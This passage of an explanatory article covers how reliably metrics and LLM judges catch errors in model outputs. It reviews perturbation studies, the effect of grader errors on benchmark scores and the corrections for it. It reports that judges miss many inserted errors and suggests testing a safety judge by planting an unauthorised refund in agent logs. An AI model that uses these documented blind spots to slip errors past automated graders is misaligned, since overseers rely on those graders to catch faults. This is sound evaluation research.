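3. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of results, which they call the meta-correlation.

The meta-correlation is close to 1 if the metrics that best detect artificial damage also agree best with people. The researchers tested seven metrics in several configurations and used three open-weight models to create the damage.

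The method worked best for question answering, where the meta-correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 on questions in Czech and Slovak. For summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model that damaged the texts, and for translation from English to Czech it never exceeded 0.5. It reached up to 0.95 for translation from Czech to Ukrainian, but part of the cause was trivial. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it performed badly on both tests.

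BLEU followed neither the damage levels nor the human ratings well. A simpler metric, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, often matched or beat the trained metrics. This suggests that a good metric doesn't have to be complicated, but the evidence concerns average quality across many texts, so it doesn't show that chrF would react strongly to a missing "not".

The six levels are also only instructions to a model, so a text written at level 3 may be no worse than one written at level 2. This is probably more likely in languages such as Hausa and Zulu, where models are weaker.

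### Errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed

LLM judges can read for meaning, so they should do better with individual errors. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,400 altered answers. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered 500 prompts and then inserted errors into its own answers. Graduate students reviewed every alteration and decided whether it deserved a lower score.

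The errors fell into 22 categories in four groups:

- **Long-form writing:** bad spelling or grammar, vagueness, and events in the wrong order
- **Facts:** a wrong name, a changed number (1987 became 1887), or a negated statement
- **Instructions:** doing more or less than the prompt asked, or ignoring the required format
- **Reasoning:** miscalculations, wrong units, or a wrong formula (πr² became 2πr).

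Another 516 of the 2,400 alterations were harmless.

The researchers compared three grading formats, in which a judge scored one answer alone, chose the better of two answers, or scored an answer against a reference answer. The judge missed an error if it gave the faulty answer the same score as the original in the first format, didn't choose the original in the second, or gave the faulty answer full marks in the third. The table shows some of GPT-4 Turbo's results.

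| Format | Writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| One answer, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Two answers, with a criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| One answer, with a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

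Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that even the best judges missed more than half of the errors on average, and that simple instructions worked better than rubrics for scoring a single answer. GPT-4 Turbo's results cast doubt on the second conclusion. Without a rubric, its score changed for 46% of factual errors but also for 29% of harmless changes, a difference of 17 percentage points. With a rubric, the figures were 27% and 4%, a difference of 23 points. The rubric made score changes less frequent, but a change was a better sign of a factual error.

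The same check shows that Llama 3 70B missed few errors because it marked down nearly everything. With a reference answer, it missed only 1% to 5% of them, fewer than any other judge, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless versions.

The good results with a reference answer also somewhat overstate the judge's ability to find errors. The researchers made each faulty answer by altering the reference, so the judge could find the error by comparing two almost identical texts. An ordinary answer differs from its reference in many harmless ways, so a difference is not necessarily an error.

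Sometimes a judge pointed out the error when explaining its score but didn't lower the score. Counting these cases as successes raised the success rate only slightly. Widening the scale from three points to five also made little difference.

### What has improved since 2024

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer judges. In MT-Bench, a judge scores a conversation from 1 to 10. For GSM8K's maths problems, it passes or fails an answer together with its reasoning. Two models wrote the alterations, so the table gives ranges.

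| Judge | MT-Bench errors noticed | MT-Bench harmless changes that affected the result | GSM8K errors noticed | GSM8K harmless changes that affected the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63–65% | 6% | 41–55% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65–69% | 12% | 49–68% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47–53% | 2–3% | 9–10% | 4% |

The two larger judges detected about two thirds of the errors in conversations, whereas GPT-4 Turbo detected fewer than half of the errors in writing, facts and instructions when it scored each answer on its own. The larger judges also reacted to far fewer harmless changes than GPT-4 Turbo did without a rubric. This is probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the errors differed. The MT-Bench rules also made the judges' results look better, because any drop in score counted as detecting an error, while a change of up to one point after a harmless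 alteration didn't count against them.

The GSM8K results are less reassuring because GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed between a third and three fifths of the inserted errors, even though they gave the right verdict on 96% to 98% of the unaltered answers. Language models both wrote and checked these errors, so some may not have justified failing the answer. DeepSeek's detection rate rose from 49% to 68% when a different model wrote the errors.

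Hassell and colleagues also found that DeepSeek missed every violation of a required format in one set of conversations. When they reordered the rubric's criteria, its result changed in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when it marked the same conversation again. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that changes to an answer's formatting made judges less reliable than changes to its wording did. Models format their answers differently, so this could affect their rankings.

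### Errors in long documents

Judges do worse when they have more to read. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues inserted errors into the work of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Each of the 472 pairs had an original and a version with an added error, such as a claim its evidence didn't support. Two people with graduate-level training checked every pair. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

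The best judge succeeded in 45.7% of the pairs with reasoning errors, 54.5% of those with tool-use errors, and 47.5% of those with errors in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 19.3% of the pairs with reasoning errors. A judge failed if it gave both versions the same score or scored the faulty one higher. Random scores without ties would succeed half the time, so a result of 50% doesn't mean that the judge noticed half of the errors.

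Judges did much better when they marked one step or passage at a time. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some problems are visible only in the whole document, such as a report that gradually drifts away from the question. Judges were better at noticing these when they marked everything together.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, asked models to locate an error instead of giving a score. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 to insert an error into each of a set of peer-reviewed machine-learning papers, undermining one of the paper's main claims. Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. A model succeeded if one of its passages contained the error.

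GPT-5 did best on the 713 altered papers. It found the inserted error in 39.1% of them within ten guesses, but in only 9.0% with its first guess. It typically listed nine passages, and a reviewer would have to check them all for a 39% chance of seeing the error.

Xi and colleagues deliberately removed easy errors, including any that the model that inserted them could find again, so these results don't measure the share of all errors that the models would notice. Only 7% of the errors inserted by GPT-5 passed the filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's. People who examined 59 errors from each model judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be valid, so faulty test items explain little of the low success rate. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

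### How a grader's mistakes change a benchmark score

If a grader accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a gets this score on average:

recorded accuracy = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 87% |
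| 100% | 95% |

True scores below 75% come out too high, and those above it come out too low. A ten-point gap between two models shrinks to eight, because the judge's errors multiply every difference by s − f, here 0.8. This quantity, called Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both equally often. A lenient judge can make a weak model look much better than it is, which errors in an answer key cannot do.

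Someone who knows s and f can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (recorded accuracy − f)/(s − f)

A recorded accuracy of 79% corrects to (0.79 − 0.15)/0.8, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Evaluators don't know s and f exactly, so they estimate them from a sample of answers that people have also marked (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

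*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which an LLM judge had classified as similar or not. On a sample that people had labelled, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled three of 94 other pairs as similar, so s is 0.871 and f is 0.032. If the judge labelled 10% of all pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be (0.10 − 0.032)/(0.871 − 0.032), or 8.1%. With only 70 similar pairs in the sample, the estimate of s has a standard error of four percentage points, which also makes the corrected figure less certain.

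The correction is least reliable when the judge is poor. It divides by J = s − f, so it multiplies any error in the recorded score by 1.25 when J is 0.8 and by 5 when J is 0.2.

### When the judge treats two models differently

An evaluator who uses one correction for every model assumes that s and f are the same for all of them. This assumption may be false if the judge finds one model's wrong answers more persuasive than another's.

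Suppose model X has a true accuracy of 82% and model Y 80%. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from both, but it accepts 15% of X's wrong answers and 30% of Y's. X's recorded accuracy is then 80.6% and Y's is 82%. If the evaluator estimates the judge's acceptance rates from X's answers and uses them to correct both scores, X gets 82% and Y gets 83.75%. The correction widens Y's false lead from 1.4 points to 1.75. Adding more test questions would narrow the error bars without fixing the ranking.

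*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Gemma 4's J was similar for the two models' answers in maths (0.64 and 0.67) but very different in biology (0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen). Applying the same correction to both models in biology, the more difficult subject, gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

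The remedy is to have people mark a sample of each model's answers. One method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy people found in that sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people mark 200 of a model's 2,000 answers and find that 80% are right. The judge accepts 79% of the same 200 answers but only 77% of all 2,000, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the whole test. The simplest adjustment is 77 − 79 = −2 points, which gives an estimate of 78%. PPI++ usually makes only part of this adjustment, in a proportion chosen to reduce random error.

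This method performed much better in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs new human marking for every model, which reduces the saving that made an LLM judge attractive. If a judge's J is very low, Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

An inserted error may be easier for a grader to notice than one a model makes by itself. Suppose someone changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg but leaves a later sentence that gives the daily total as 20 mg. The grader can catch this error by comparing the two sentences. A model that made the same mistake itself would probably have written 200 mg as the total, so the grader would need knowledge of the medicine to catch it.

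*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to produce more natural errors by putting a false value in the source passages that a model reads before it answers a question. If the model adopts the value, it writes the faulty answer itself, so the rest of the answer is likely to fit the error. The judges then receive this answer with the original passages and must detect the conflict. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge their own answers and one another's, so the design can also show whether a judge misses its own mistakes.

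But inserted errors aren't always easier to notice. FLAWS filtered its errors, and its insertion prompt allowed changes to several passages so that each error would fit the rest of the paper. Detection rates from inserted errors are therefore better for comparing judges on the same material than for estimating how many mistakes they would miss in ordinary use.

### Agreement with people can hide rare, serious misses

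Researchers often validate a grader by comparing its scores with human scores. This shows whether the grader agrees with people on typical outputs, but serious errors may be too rare to affect the result. If one output in 50 contains a dangerous mistake and the rest are fine, a grader that approves everything will agree with a careful human marker 98% of the time.

In the hotel descriptions, for example, the share of words that a description had in common with its source correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who saw no error in it, better than many metrics that are more complex. Yet Schmidtová and colleagues point out that this measure easily fails on negation. Of 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors, they judged only two serious enough that a customer might demand compensation or the company's reputation might suffer. A metric could miss both and still correlate well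 with the human ratings.

Human ratings can be poor too. Of the 60 marked passages, 32 contained no real error, and only 24% of the crowd workers passed two simple attention checks. A low correlation with human ratings may therefore mean that the raters were careless. LLM judges weren't a dependable replacement on this task, since GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few.

Serious errors are rare, so evaluators can insert them on purpose to get as many as a test needs. A judge that catches all of 30 inserted overdoses might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Catching all of 300 lowers that limit to about 1%.

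### Consequences for tests that use LLM judges

Grader mistakes affect some of the proposed measures more than they affect accuracy. An agent that solves a task in all five attempts should score 1 on pass^5. If the grader has a 95% chance of accepting each correct answer and its mistakes are independent, the agent passes all five only 77% of the time. The evaluator could mistake the grader's inconsistency for the agent's.

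Severity weights also make the detection rate for critical errors matter far more than the overall detection rate. On a scale that gives 25 penalty points for a critical error and 1 for a minor one, a translation with one critical and three minor errors should receive 28 points. The total falls to 27 if the judge misses one minor error, but to 3 if it misses the critical one.

When a program can check something, such as the final state of a database, it avoids these problems. For everything else, evaluators should test the judge on the kind of material it will mark. Someone using a judge to assess agents' safety could add an unauthorised refund to the logs of clean runs and count how often the judge reports it. Evaluators should also include harmless changes in the test, and report results separately for each level of severity and each model. It would probably also help to mark long outputs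 step by step, then reread the whole for problems that no single step reveals.

Hassell and colleagues offer software that automates much of this without human marking, but they warn that a judge can stay stable under every alteration and still apply the wrong standard. If a judge wrongly treats 100 mg as the correct dose, it will pass every paraphrase of an answer that recommends 100 mg, and only someone who knows the right dose can find the mistake.
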